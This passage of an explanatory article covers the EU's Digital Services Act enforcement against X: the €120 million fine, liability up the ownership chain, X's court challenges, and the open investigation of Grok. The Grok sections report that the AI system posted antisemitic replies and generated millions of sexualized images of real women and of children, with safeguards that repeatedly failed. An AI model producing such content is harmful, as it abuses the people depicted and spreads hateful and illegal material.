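# The EU's Digital Services Act cases against X, including its investigation of Grok

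## How X came under the Digital Services Act and how the cases proceeded

The Digital Services Act (DSA), formally Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, is the European Union's main law on the conduct of online services such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. It places the heaviest duties on the largest services, which the European Commission, the EU's executive body, supervises directly. X, formerly Twitter, is one of them. Elon Musk bought it on 27 October 2022, and the Commission has been investigating it since 2023.

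Three of the Commission's cases against X ended on 5 December 2025 with a fine of €120 million. This was the first non-compliance decision under the law, according to Pingen (2026) in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*. The fine is now before the EU's General Court. A fourth case, on illegal content and information manipulation, is still open. In January 2026 the Commission also began investigating how X had deployed Grok, an AI system made by Musk's company xAI and built into X.

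### What the law requires

The DSA governs how services detect, flag and remove illegal content. Other laws define which content is illegal, as EU Monitor's *Questions and Answers* explains. The DSA also rules out any general obligation on services to monitor what their users post. Most of its duties concern procedure and design. Platforms must give users a way to report illegal content and to complain about moderation decisions, and they must handle reports diligently and objectively. Article 25 forbids interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. The Commission later applied it to X's blue checkmark, the "verified" badge that X has sold with subscriptions since November 2022.

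The text that the Council of the EU and the European Parliament adopted in 2022 places further duties on platforms with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population. The Commission must first designate the platform, and the duties begin four months after it notifies the provider.

The central duty is to assess systemic risk. At least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks, a very large platform must examine the dangers that arise from its design, its algorithms and the way people use it. The law names four groups:

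- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, including privacy, human dignity and freedom of expression;
- harm to civic debate, elections and public security;
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors, or people's physical and mental well-being.

The platform must then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has found, paying particular attention to how those measures affect fundamental rights.

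Other duties let outsiders scrutinize the platform. It must pay for an independent audit of its compliance every year and publish the audit and risk reports. It must keep a public, searchable archive of the advertisements it has shown. It must also give eligible researchers access to the service's public data, in real time where technically possible, to study systemic risks in the EU.

Much of this depends on the platforms, which write their own risk assessments and hire their own auditors. *The Role of Requests for Information in Governing Digital Platforms* (2025), a case study of the X investigation, warns that platforms may come to choose auditors because their benchmarks are lenient. The system then depends heavily on what the Commission can find out for itself.

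### How enforcement works

An investigation usually starts with a request for information, a formal letter of questions. A platform that receives a "simple" request can be fined only if its answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading. If the Commission issues the request "by decision", it can also fine the platform for not answering. Either fine is capped at 1% of annual income or worldwide turnover. Some matters end at this stage. LinkedIn, for example, announced changes to its targeted advertising after such a letter (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2024).

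If the answers do not satisfy the Commission, it can open formal proceedings. Doing so does not establish a breach, but it takes the matter over from national regulators. The Commission can then interview people who consent, inspect premises, order a company to keep documents and, in urgent cases, impose interim measures. The platform can offer commitments, and if the Commission makes them binding, the case can end without a fine. TikTok did this in one of its cases, and the Commission accepted its commitments on the same day it fined X.

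Before ruling on a case, the Commission must send the platform preliminary findings that set out the suspected breaches and possible remedies. The platform has at least 14 days to reply and may see the Commission's file, except for confidential information and internal documents. The Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, also gives an opinion. The Commission must take "utmost account" of it but makes the decision itself.

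In a non-compliance decision, the Commission can fine a provider up to 6% of its total worldwide annual turnover if the breach was intentional or negligent. It sets the amount based on the nature, gravity, duration and recurrence of the breach. It can add periodic penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the provider fails to comply. For a company with an annual turnover of €1 billion, the fine would be capped at €60 million and the periodic penalty at about €137,000 a day. The EU's courts can cancel, reduce or increase either. The Commission can ask a national regulator to seek restrictions on access to the service only when all these powers have failed and serious harm persists.

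### The cases against X

According to Lacourt (2024), in *European Commission opens formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act*, X had 112 million monthly users in the EU when the Commission designated it on 25 April 2023. That was about two and a half times the threshold for designation. X's duties took effect on 28 August. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), which contains the fullest account of the procedure, records that X had not submitted its risk assessment, the first of these duties, by that date. The Commission wrote to X on 5 September with questions about elections and civic debate, and X delivered the assessment on 14 September, 17 days late.

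The Commission sent X its first request for information on 12 October, five days after Hamas attacked Israel. The request covered ten provisions of the law, including those on illegal content, risk assessment, advertising and data access. It did not cover Article 25, on deceptive design, which the Commission added when it opened formal proceedings on 18 December 2023, in four cases numbered DSA.100100 to DSA.100103. The press release, reproduced in CDE Almería's *Commission opens formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act*, cites as grounds X's risk assessment, its transparency report of 3 November and its replies, which dealt in part with illegal content about the Hamas attacks.

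Over the next six months the Commission sent four more simple requests, one of them about generative AI. It also interviewed outsiders, ran its own tests of X's interface and met the company's representatives four times. On 12 July 2024 it extended the proceedings to Musk personally and to the companies he controls, and issued preliminary findings in three of the four cases. Margrethe Vestager, then executive vice-president, noted in the European Commission's *Commission sends preliminary findings to X* (2024) that these were the first preliminary findings under the DSA.

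X and the Commission spent the rest of the summer disputing access to the file. X's lawyers wanted their own copies of all the documents, with confidential passages removed. The Commission gave them the documents it had cited in the findings, and let named outside advisers read the unredacted file in a data room at its offices for five working days. The advisers used all five days and did not ask for more, but they argued afterwards that the arrangement compromised X's defence. The Commission released 33 further documents on 30 August and rejected nearly all the remaining requests.

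The Commission also twice extended X's deadline for replying to its findings, from 9 August to 5 September and then to 26 September, when X replied. This gave X about ten weeks, compared with a legal minimum of two. The Board, made up of national regulators, gave its views on the findings on 9 August, before X had replied. The findings were also addressed to Musk, who did not ask for the file or submit observations.

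More than 14 months then passed before the decision. In February 2025 X asked for "prompt feedback or guidance" on its arguments. The Commission answered two days later that it was still investigating and was available for discussions. New lawyers for X asked for the file and for feedback again on 28 November 2025. The Commission refused, and adopted its decision a week after their letter.

That decision closed cases DSA.100101, DSA.100102 and DSA.100103 but left DSA.100100 open. The Commission found that the blue checkmark deceived users, that X's advertising repository was inadequate and that X obstructed researchers' access to public data.

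X had 60 working days to explain how it would end the deceptive use of the checkmark, and 90 to submit an action plan on advertising and data access. The requirements differ because the law prescribes action plans only for breaches of the duties specific to very large platforms, while the ban on deceptive design applies more widely. After the Board gives its opinion on an action plan, the Commission decides whether the measures are sufficient and sets a period for carrying them out. The Commission accepted X's plan on 15 July 2026, as Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reported.

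| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 25 April 2023 | The Commission designates X as a very large online platform |
| 28 August 2023 | X's additional duties begin |
| 14 September 2023 | X submits its first risk assessment, late |
| 12 October 2023 | The Commission sends its first request for information |
| 18 December 2023 | Formal proceedings open in four cases |
| 14 March 2024 | The Commission asks X about generative AI |
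| 12 July 2024 | The Commission issues preliminary findings in three cases and extends the proceedings to Musk |
| 26 September 2024 | X replies to the preliminary findings |
| 17 January 2025 | In the continuing investigation, the Commission orders X to retain documents, demands information by decision and requests access to technical interfaces |
| 5 December 2025 | The Commission fines X €120 million and closes three cases |
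| 26 January 2026 | The Commission opens an investigation into Grok and X's recommender systems, the software that selects and ranks posts |
| 15 July 2026 | The Commission accepts X's action plan |
| December 2026 | DSA.100100 and the Grok investigation remain undecided |

The DSA sets no deadline for ending proceedings, so other cases offer the best measure of the pace. The European Commission's list of enforcement actions, updated in November 2026, contains two later fines, both on shopping platforms: €200 million for Temu and €550 million for AliExpress. X's case took nearly 24 months from the opening of proceedings to the fine, compared with 19 for Temu's and 28 for AliExpress's. The interval between preliminary findings and fine was longest for X, at nearly 17 months, compared with 10 for Temu and 13 for AliExpress. Extensions granted to X account for only seven weeks of that interval.

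Outsiders could follow little of this as it happened. *The Role of Requests for Information in Governing Digital Platforms* criticises the Commission for announcing most steps through press releases without publishing the underlying documents. The Commission refused a request to release X's 2023 risk assessment, arguing that DSA files are presumed confidential. In November 2024 the European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU institutions, called that refusal maladministration.

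### The four positions

The Commission says it is enforcing transparency and safety duties that apply to every very large platform. European Interest's *Digital Services Act* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the executive vice-president in charge, as saying that the fine held X responsible for "undermining users' rights and evading accountability".

X objected to all three findings, arguing that the rules are vague and that the Commission punished it without first giving guidance on what they required. Musk regards the law as a tool of censorship. None of the three breaches concerns what users may post, but the open case DSA.100100 deals with X's handling of illegal content.

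The US government sees the DSA as European overreach against American companies and a threat to free speech. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, describes intense pressure from Washington to scale back enforcement. However, the two larger fines were against Chinese-owned platforms.

Researchers and campaigners largely support the Commission's approach but want it to act faster and go further. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the fine in *EU stands up to Big Tech with €120 million fine to X* (2025) as proof that the law can have real consequences. Vergnolle, a legal researcher, questions the value of new rules on AI when the Commission has yet to enforce the existing ones vigorously.

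## Who is liable for the fine, and whether it will stand

The Commission addressed its decision to three companies and Elon Musk, whom it placed at the top of the ownership chain. X Internet Unlimited Company, in Dublin, runs X in the EU. X Holdings Corp., which is American, owns the Dublin company through a chain of subsidiaries, and X.AI Holdings Corp. has owned X Holdings since March 2025. All four are jointly and severally liable, so the Commission can collect the whole €120 million from any one of them. X's companies and Musk have asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. The ruling will affect other platforms too, because it bears on how far up an ownership chain the DSA applies and whose turnover is used to cap a fine.

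### Who counts as the provider of X

The DSA places its duties on the "provider" of a service but does not define the word. When the Commission designated X in April 2023, it addressed the designation to the Irish company alone and sent copies to two of its American parents. But in July 2024 it treated Musk and every company he controlled as the provider. This "Musk Group" included the rocket maker SpaceX, the brain-implant company Neuralink, the tunnelling firm The Boring Company and xAI. The Commission relied on X's reply to a request for information, in which the Irish company wrote that it believed Musk controlled them.

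In its final decision, the European Commission kept its theory of liability but dropped SpaceX, Neuralink and The Boring Company from the list of addressees. It maintained that none of X's arguments had undermined its conclusion, but the change meets one of X's most practical objections, which was that those companies worked in unrelated markets and the Commission had never asked them about their shareholdings.

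The Commission first read "provider" in its everyday sense, as any person or company that provides a service. It then considered the law's purpose. A subsidiary that only carries out its parent's instructions cannot guarantee compliance, it reasoned, so the duties have to bind whoever makes the decisions. It found further support in the rules on fines, because the DSA takes its definition of turnover from EU merger law, which refers to "undertakings". Competition law can treat several companies under common control as one undertaking, or "economic unit".

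The Commission also took its test of control from competition law. In *Akzo Nobel* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice held that a parent owning 100% of a subsidiary is presumed to exercise decisive influence over it, unless the parent proves otherwise. X Holdings indirectly owns all of the Irish company, and X.AI Holdings owns all of X Holdings, so the presumption covers both holding companies.

It does not cover Musk, who was the majority shareholder of X Holdings in 2024 but not its only one, so the Commission had to prove his control. It cited X's statement that he "ultimately controls" X Holdings, the company's articles of association, documents from the 2022 takeover and his own posts. In those posts, Musk announced the paid checkmark in November 2022 and, in February 2023, defended the end of free access to Twitter's API, which researchers had used to collect data.

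X first objects that EU decisions bind only the parties they are addressed to, and that the Commission designated only the Irish company. The Commission replied that it designates services under the DSA, whereas it designates undertakings under the Digital Markets Act, a sister law on competition. It added that it has no power to investigate a platform's ownership before designation.

X also pointed out that the legislators wrote "provider" rather than "undertaking". The Commission's answer to this point is weaker. It acknowledged that EU laws on services sometimes define "provider" as a single person or company and sometimes as an economic unit.

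The third objection rests on *Sumal* (2021), in which the Court of Justice allowed a claim for damages against a subsidiary over its parent's breach of competition law, provided there was a specific link between the subsidiary's business and the breach. X argued that the Commission had never looked for such a link among Musk's companies. The Commission answered that *Sumal* concerns liability passing from parent to subsidiary. Here it passes from subsidiary to parent, and the Commission cited *Skanska* (2019) as confirming that no such link is then needed.

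*Sumal* helps X less now that SpaceX and the others are gone from the list. Musk might meet its test anyway, since his posts dealt with the checkmark and data access, the subjects of two of the three breaches. Whether the economic unit doctrine applies to the DSA at all is a harder question. Both judgments interpreted competition law, and X can argue that the legislators borrowed from that field only to calculate turnover. *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) concludes that the Commission has made DSA enforcement a matter of corporate governance as well as platform governance.

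X.AI Holdings has arguments of its own because it became X's parent only on 28 March 2025, when Musk brought X and xAI under one owner. By then the breaches had lasted 19 of the 27 months for which the Commission imposed the fine. The Commission had sent its preliminary findings to the Irish company, X Holdings and Musk eight months before the merger. On the question of designation, the Commission argued that notifying one part of an economic unit notifies the whole. That reasoning is harder to apply to a company that became a parent after the findings were sent, because the DSA gives companies the right to reply before they are fined.

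The cap on this fine depends on turnover in the financial year before the decision, so mergers after December 2025 do not change it. They could matter in a later case, because any company that came to own X.AI Holdings outright would face the *Akzo* presumption, and its turnover could raise the cap.

### How the Commission set the amount

A fine requires intent or negligence. X denied both, arguing that it had acted in good faith and that the provisions were vague and no court had yet interpreted them. The Commission found that X had acted intentionally "or, at the very least, negligently". It reasoned that excusing a company because a law is new would delay the law's application, against the legislators' wishes. It also noted that X had almost two decades of experience in giving researchers data.

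It then imposed a separate fine for each breach.

| Breach | Fine | Nature of the breach | Turnover at which the fine equals 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue checkmark | €45 million | Particularly serious | €750 million |
| Advertising repository | €35 million | At least serious | About €583 million |
| Researchers' access to data | €40 million | At least serious | About €667 million |
| All three | €120 million | | €2 billion |

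The checkmark drew the largest fine. The Commission considered that it harmed users directly, while the other two breaches directly harmed researchers and supervisors, and harmed users only indirectly. To assess gravity, the Commission pointed to X's reach, which was over 109 million monthly users in the EU at the time of the preliminary findings and about 95 million in X's report of April 2025. It also considered deterrence and what X might have earned from the breaches, such as subscriptions sold with the checkmark and fees charged to researchers. It classed 27 months as a medium duration, found no aggravating circumstances and counted the law's novelty in X's favour.

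No formula connects these factors to the sums. The Commission argued that when it has no guidelines on fines, EU case law requires it only to show clearly which factors it considered. The factors explain why the fine for the checkmark was larger than the one for the advertising repository, but not why it was €45 million rather than €30 million or €90 million.

The Commission applies the 6% cap to each fine separately, so a turnover of €750 million would be enough for the largest. It omits X Holdings' 2024 turnover from its published text but states that even the combined €120 million is within 6% of that figure. X Holdings must therefore have had a turnover of at least €2 billion, or about $2.16 billion at the exchange rate the Commission used, so the total is within the cap without counting Musk's other businesses. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US*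 (2025) described the fine as lower than expected and not based on those businesses' revenues.

X wants only the Irish company's turnover to count. If the Court agreed, and that turnover was below €750 million, at least the checkmark fine would exceed the cap. The Commission instead measures the cap against the turnover of the whole unit "ultimately controlled by Mr. Elon Musk". X did not supply that figure when asked, and the Commission mentions X.AI Holdings' turnover separately. SpaceX's turnover might therefore still count towards the cap, although SpaceX is not liable for the fine. The outcome of this case does not depend on that, but each additional €10 billion of turnover would raise the ceiling on a single fine by €600 million.

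### X's complaints about procedure

X's procedural case centres on the data room of August 2024, where its outside advisers had five days to read about 3,800 documents. X's own staff could not enter. The advisers worked on four laptops without an internet connection, two of which crashed. Commission officials sat in the room, and X argued that their presence prevented its lawyers from discussing strategy freely. X also argued that most of the documents were not confidential and so did not need these precautions.

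The Commission had answers to most of the practical complaints. The advisers never asked for a separate room to talk in. Technicians came within two minutes of each crash. Only five documents contained redactions, and the advisers declined an offer to read them in full on paper. X could also have had the documents cited in the preliminary findings two weeks sooner. The Commission notified the findings on 15 July, but X did not specifically request the documents until 31 July, and it received them the next day.

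These replies do not resolve X's complaint about access to documents. The Commission acknowledged that the data room held non-confidential documents as well as confidential ones, and defended the arrangement as quicker. A company can obtain copies of documents not cited in the findings only if it shows that they are "indispensable" to its defence. X objected that the Commission is in no position to judge what its opponent needs.

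X cited the General Court's judgment in *Bulgarian Energy Holding*, a competition case, to argue that excessive reliance on a data room can breach the rights of the defence. The Commission had appealed against that judgment, and it also argued that the case was different because no specific regulation governed the procedure then, whereas one does under the DSA. But the Commission wrote that regulation, and X had blamed the Commission's rules for many of the problems. If the Court finds the regulation unfair, compliance with it will not settle the matter.

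X also accused the Commission of selecting evidence to suit its case. The Commission had interviewed outsiders instead of sending them formal requests, which carry penalties for misleading answers. X claimed that officials had influenced the written record of one interview. About 15 documents were missing until X's advisers noticed. The Commission said these were mainly drafts, along with a confidential research report, and that it had relied on none of them.

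The complaint about interviews is weaker if, as the Commission said, its findings relied mainly on evidence it gathered itself. Fabbri judges most of that evidence to be scientifically reproducible, meaning that researchers could in principle reach the same results without access to confidential material.

### The case before the General Court

Three challenges reached the Court's register on 16 February 2026. *X challenges €120m Digital Services Act fine at EU court* (Brandstätter and Crofts, 2026) reported that Musk brought one, X.AI Holdings another, and the Irish company and X Holdings the third jointly. The joint action is case T-114/26, and Musk's is T-121/26. In a statement quoted by Bitdefender, a security company, X complained of "grave procedural errors" and "a tortured interpretation of the obligations under the DSA". *X challenges EU's evidence handling in Digital Services Act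 court appeal* (Brandstätter and Hirst, 2026) reported that X is contesting the handling of evidence and the conditions of access to documents.

EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) lists the eight pleas in X.AI Holdings' action, T-120/26. In the three about liability, the company argues that the Commission never designated it, misread "provider" and wrongly applied the doctrine of the economic unit. On the last point, it adds that the Commission had no reason to disregard the corporate form because nobody had misused it. In a fourth plea, it argues that the Commission fined it without first notifying it of the objections, disclosing all the evidence or granting full access to the file.

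Three more pleas challenge the Commission's interpretation of each article it found X had breached. In the last plea, X.AI Holdings argues that the fine is poorly reasoned and wrongly calculated, and objects to paying for a period before it was incorporated.

The company has asked the Court to annul the whole decision or, failing that, the parts that apply to X.AI Holdings, or at least its fines. The Court could therefore release X.AI Holdings and leave the findings of breach in place. The other addressees would still owe the full amount, because each is liable for all of it. The group would save money only if it won on the breaches, the procedure or the calculation of the fine. In the meantime, the fine must be covered by a bank guarantee or a provisional payment.

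On 24 September 2026 the US government applied to join the case on the side of X and Musk. Under the Court's statute, a non-EU state must show an interest in the result to join a case. According to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026), its interest is in protecting American digital companies and the accepted limits of territorial jurisdiction. Brett Shumate, an assistant attorney general, accused the Commission of trying to reach "American companies not present or operating within its jurisdiction".

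The department's other argument concerns the "corporate veil", the principle that shareholders are not generally liable for a company's debts. The department objects that the Commission pursued Musk as a private individual and drew in "entirely separate and unrelated" American companies.

That last charge fits the July 2024 list much better than the final decision, whose addressees are all in X's chain of ownership. On jurisdiction, the Commission can point to X's tens of millions of users in the EU and its operating company in Dublin. The department's objection to Musk's liability is stronger. Holding a man personally liable for his companies' breaches goes further than holding a parent company liable for a subsidiary it wholly owns, and the law the Commission relies on does not define "provider".

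Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, replied the next day that the EU has a "sovereign right" to make laws protecting its citizens. Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X after the US backs*, quote him as saying the Commission had "a solid case" and was ready to defend it in court. He did not expect the dispute to damage wider relations with Washington, including talks on tariffs.

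### The charge of censorship

American politicians attacked the fine as censorship. Fortune (2025) reported that, before the Commission announced its decision, Vice President JD Vance accused it of seeking to fine X "for not engaging in censorship". Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the fine an attack on the American people. ADF International, a campaign group supporting X in court, likewise calls the DSA a "censorship law" in *X challenges €120m fine under EU censorship law at top European court* (2026).

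The public could not check these claims against the decision until 28 January 2026, when Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee released it. The Commission did not publish it until May, according to MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026). The Republicans called the Commission's reasoning "weak and a pretext for censorship" and then published a 160-page report on European regulation. They argued that the Commission was punishing X for trivial faults in its advertising repository, for denying data to "pro-censorship pseudoscientists" and for withholding data about American content. They said the Commission's ultimate purpose was to make X comply or face a ban.

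Jackson and Szóka (2026), in *How the House Judiciary GOP Misread Europe's €120 million X Decision*, compared these charges with the text of the decision and found that none of the three breaches concerned content. They argue that selling a "verified" badge without clearly telling users that its meaning had changed would probably count as deception under American law too. On data access, they found that X had turned away American researchers who wanted data to study risks within the EU, not data about American speech. Redactions in the passage the Republicans cited make it impossible to be certain of this, but the data is public and X sells it.

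The decision does not order X to remove any post or suspend any account. It comes closest to regulating speech in its remedy for the checkmark, which requires X to stop "misleading algorithmic amplification" of accounts that carry it. Compliance would change how prominently X shows those accounts' posts, though the change would depend on the badge, not the opinion expressed. X.AI Holdings argues in court that the Commission applied the ban on deceptive design in a way that conflicts with the DSA's aim of promoting free speech.

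The Republicans' suspicion of researchers also has some basis in the law. The Commission wrote that blocking researchers had impeded its supervision of X's duties on systemic risk. Those duties cover illegal content and civic debate, so access to data can later lead to pressure over moderation, but X's fine was for withholding the data. A ban is also possible, but only as a last resort.

In July 2024, after the preliminary findings, Musk claimed that the Commission had offered X an "illegal secret deal" under which it would escape a fine if it quietly censored speech. Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible, denied that any such deal had existed and said that X's own team had asked how a settlement would work. The two sides could have discussed commitments like those TikTok offered, but that would not explain a demand for secret censorship.

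Musk has not published evidence of such a demand. X had an obvious chance to raise it two months later in its formal reply to the findings, but its procedural objections all concerned access to the file, the completeness of the file, and the Commission's refusal to release more documents. The alleged deal is not among X.AI Holdings' eight pleas either.

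## Grok and the investigations still open

Beyond the cases that ended in the fine, the Commission is still investigating how X deployed Grok, ranks posts through its recommender system and deals with illegal content. By early December 2026, the Commission had announced no preliminary findings on any of these.

### The Commission's questions about AI

The Commission first asked X about generative AI on 14 March 2024, in a request also sent to five other platforms and two search engines. They had until 5 April to answer questions about protecting elections and until 26 April to answer the rest, as the law firm Pinsent Masons reported in *Gen-AI risk management under Digital Services Act scrutiny*.

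In July 2025, an update led Grok to post antisemitic and pro-Hitler replies to users on X. On 9 July, Poland asked the Commission to investigate under the DSA. A Polish minister said the harm came about "by design", since Grok had been newly instructed not to shy away from politically incorrect statements, according to Agence Europe, a Brussels news service. Regnier replied for the Commission that X must assess Grok's risks because it is integrated into X, according to Euronews (2025). The Commission summoned xAI's representatives to a meeting the following week, as Swindle (2025) reported in *Twitter AI’s Spree of Antisemitic Answers Provokes European Union Meeting*.

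On 19 September 2025, the European Commission sent X a formal request for information about Grok, with questions about the antisemitic posts. In early January 2026, after Grok had begun producing sexualized images of real people, the Commission announced that X must keep all internal documents and data on Grok's features until the end of 2026. X had answered a request about Grok's outputs that same week. Concerns about Holocaust denial had prompted that request, according to CADE's *European Commission orders X to retain internal records on AI chatbot Grok*.

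### The image scandal

On 29 December 2025 X introduced a feature that let users alter photographs with Grok. A user could tag the @grok account under a picture of a real person and ask it to show the person in a bikini or a sexual pose, and the account would post the result publicly. Users did this on a huge scale, mostly to women and sometimes to children.

The most widely cited estimate is in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). The center, a British nonprofit, used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok generated over 11 days, from 29 December to 9 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 images in the sample were sexualized and that 101 of those probably showed children. Scaled up to all 4.6 million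 images, that is about 3 million sexualized images, including about 23,000 of children.

The estimate that about 23,000 images appear to show children in a sexualized way is much less precise, because it rests on only 101 images. Chance variation in the sample gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, without counting any mistakes about people's ages. The sampling also cannot establish whether each image meets the legal definition of child sexual abuse material. Vergnolle, the legal researcher, describes all 23,000 as such material, while the Commission refers more cautiously to content that "may amount to" it.

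The New York Times (2026) made its own conservative estimate that, over nine days, at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualized images of women. That is close to the center's figure for women, which Newswav reported as almost two million. Not all sexualized images are illegal, and the law on pictures of adults in revealing clothing varies from country to country.

X at first put the responsibility on its users. TechSpot quoted a spokesperson as saying that X removes illegal content and suspends accounts, and that anyone who prompts Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploads it. Fatimah (2026) reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* that a post from Grok's account acknowledged "lapses in safeguards".

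On 9 January X limited the feature to paying subscribers, who could still undress people with it, as Futurism pointed out. On 14 January X stopped the @grok account, for all users in all countries, from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. X also promised that Grok would refuse to generate such pictures wherever they are illegal, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

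These limits did not stop the problem entirely. Grok's separate app went on undressing people in images after 14 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. In June, Hutchinson (2026), in *X’s Grok chatbot is still generating fake nude images*, reported research that found users could still make fake nudes with Grok. In September, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and The New York Times published new findings, which journalists interpreted differently. Hutchinson (2026), in *X continues to host CSAM content*, reported that Grok was still generating banned content. The Hungarian site PCWPlus concluded that X had reined Grok in but still could not control what its users posted.

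Reports like these show that the safeguards can fail, but they are a poor guide to how often that happens, and therefore to how much X has reduced the January surge. Musk has denied knowing that Grok ever produced "any naked underage images", according to *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos* (Robins-Early, 2026), an article about a lawsuit in which a woman alleges that Grok used photographs of her abuse to generate new illegal images.

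### What the Commission suspects

The European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January 2026, four weeks after the feature appeared. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes two suspected failures. X may not have properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform, including the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to people's physical and mental well-being. It may also have failed to send the Commission a separate risk assessment before deploying Grok features with a critical impact on those risks.

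Neither charge requires the Commission to prove that any particular image was illegal. The charge over the missing assessment is probably easier to prove, because the Commission knows what X sent it and when. X would have to argue that no assessment was due because a tool able to undress anyone in a posted photograph was unlikely to have a critical impact. X has a stronger defence to the charge that it failed to reduce risks, since it restricted the feature within 16 days. But the DSA requires platforms to look for such risks in advance, and X acted only after millions of images had appeared.

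A scandal over Grok's image feature set off the investigation. X had already changed that feature, but the Commission's Henna Virkkunen told Euronews (2026) that the investigation also covers other risks linked to Grok. Grok also writes text on X and adds context to users' posts, so the investigation could also cover its antisemitic replies of July 2025.

### How far the DSA reaches Grok

The Commission has designated X but not Grok, so the systemic risk duties can apply to Grok only through X. Article 34 extends a platform's risk assessment to its "related systems, including algorithmic systems". The law does not define "related systems", but *Digital Services Act as AI governance* (Yaşar, 2026) argues that Grok may well be one. X's users can open Grok in a tab, tag it in a post and publish what it makes. When xAI and X merged in March 2025, Musk announced that they would combine their data,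 models and staff.

If Yaşar is right, X's duties extend to the AI model behind Grok. Article 35 lists testing and adapting algorithmic systems among the ways to reduce risk, so the Commission could expect X to change what Grok can generate as well as what X displays.

X's best legal argument is that legislators designed the DSA for platforms that host other people's posts. Yaşar accepts that the law is an awkward fit for material a platform generates itself. X could add that the EU has a separate law for AI models, the AI Act, but that may weaken its case. Recital 118, an explanatory passage in the AI Act's preamble, indicates that general-purpose models embedded in a very large platform come under the DSA's rules on risk.

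The Digital Services Act is harder to apply to Grok's own app and website. X has to deal with the spread of an image made in the app if someone posts it on X. It is unclear whether X has any duty over images that never appear on X, even though xAI's models also power the version of Grok there.

The Commission could designate Grok separately. In August 2026 it designated ChatGPT, which has 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, as a very large search engine. Grok may be too small to reach the threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU. Vergnolle cites an estimate of 83.5 million monthly users for late 2025, and more than half of them would have had to be in the EU.

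The AI Act now covers part of this gap. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI "nudification" tools, which produce fake nude images of real people, along with AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban comes from an amendment adopted that summer, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). Because it targets the tools themselves, it applies regardless of a service's size or links to a platform. The law was previously so unclear that more than 50 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission whether such apps were already illegal, according to IAPP's *MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps*. The ban does not cover last winter's images, which were made before it took effect, and regulators will have to decide how it applies to a general assistant that can also produce fake nude images.

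### Grok's absence from X's risk reports

Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned or assessed Grok. X submitted the first in September 2023, two months before xAI launched Grok, so the omission is a fault only in the two later reports, which X submitted after building Grok into its platform. Vergnolle distinguishes three variants of Grok and concludes that it is either part of X's service or a related system, and that the reports should have covered it in either case.

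X did assess the risk of child sexual abuse material in general. One report calls it a "highly adversarial area" but still rates its spread as a "low risk item", because X considered its controls sufficient. Vergnolle criticises the reports for treating the protection of minors mainly as checking ages and controlling who can use X. That approach misses much of what happened with Grok, because children without accounts can also appear in altered photographs.

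X's strongest defence builds on that general assessment. X could say that it examined the danger of illegal images regardless of the tool used to make them, and that it had measures in place: removing posts, suspending accounts and working with the police. On this view, Grok resembles photo-editing software, and the person who asks for an illegal image is to blame. The comparison is weak, though, because Grok published the images from its own account, which photo-editing software does not do.

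The Commission has also rejected general risk assessments before. When it fined Temu, it found that the company had relied on information about e-commerce as a whole instead of examining the risks of its own service. It called Meta's assessment of the risks to children under 13 "incomplete and arbitrary", as Sarah K (2026) noted in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* for the Center for Countering Digital Hate. By that standard, X will struggle to defend reports that leave out its own AI system.

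### Illegal content and the recommender system

Case DSA.100100 has been open since December 2023. According to the Commission's January 2026 press release, reprinted by IT-Online, it covers X's "notice and action" mechanism for handling users' reports, X's measures against illegal content such as terrorist material, and the risk created by X's recommender system. Of the four original cases, this one is the most closely related to the dispute over censorship, because it could lead X to remove more posts. The legal test, however, is whether X's procedures and safeguards work.

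In January 2025 the Commission demanded internal documents about the recommender system and told X to preserve information on any changes to it until the end of that year. It also asked for access to some of X's commercial APIs, which let software retrieve data, according to Silicon Republic's *EU demands internal documents from X over DSA probe* (2025). CADE connects the order to concerns that X was amplifying political content ahead of Germany's elections.

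X has since changed the system. On 20 January 2026 it published the code of a new recommender built on Grok's technology. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the new version relies on a model's predictions instead of features that engineers chose by hand, and on users' reports instead of complex rules about toxicity. On 26 January the Commission extended its investigation to the new system and to all the systemic risks connected with X's recommendations.

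The Commission cannot tell from the released code alone which posts X's system favours, because the system learns from users' behaviour what to promote. X can present the release as openness, but the Commission will also need internal data and tests. Some of what it gathered in 2025 may describe a system X no longer uses.

### The complaint of slowness

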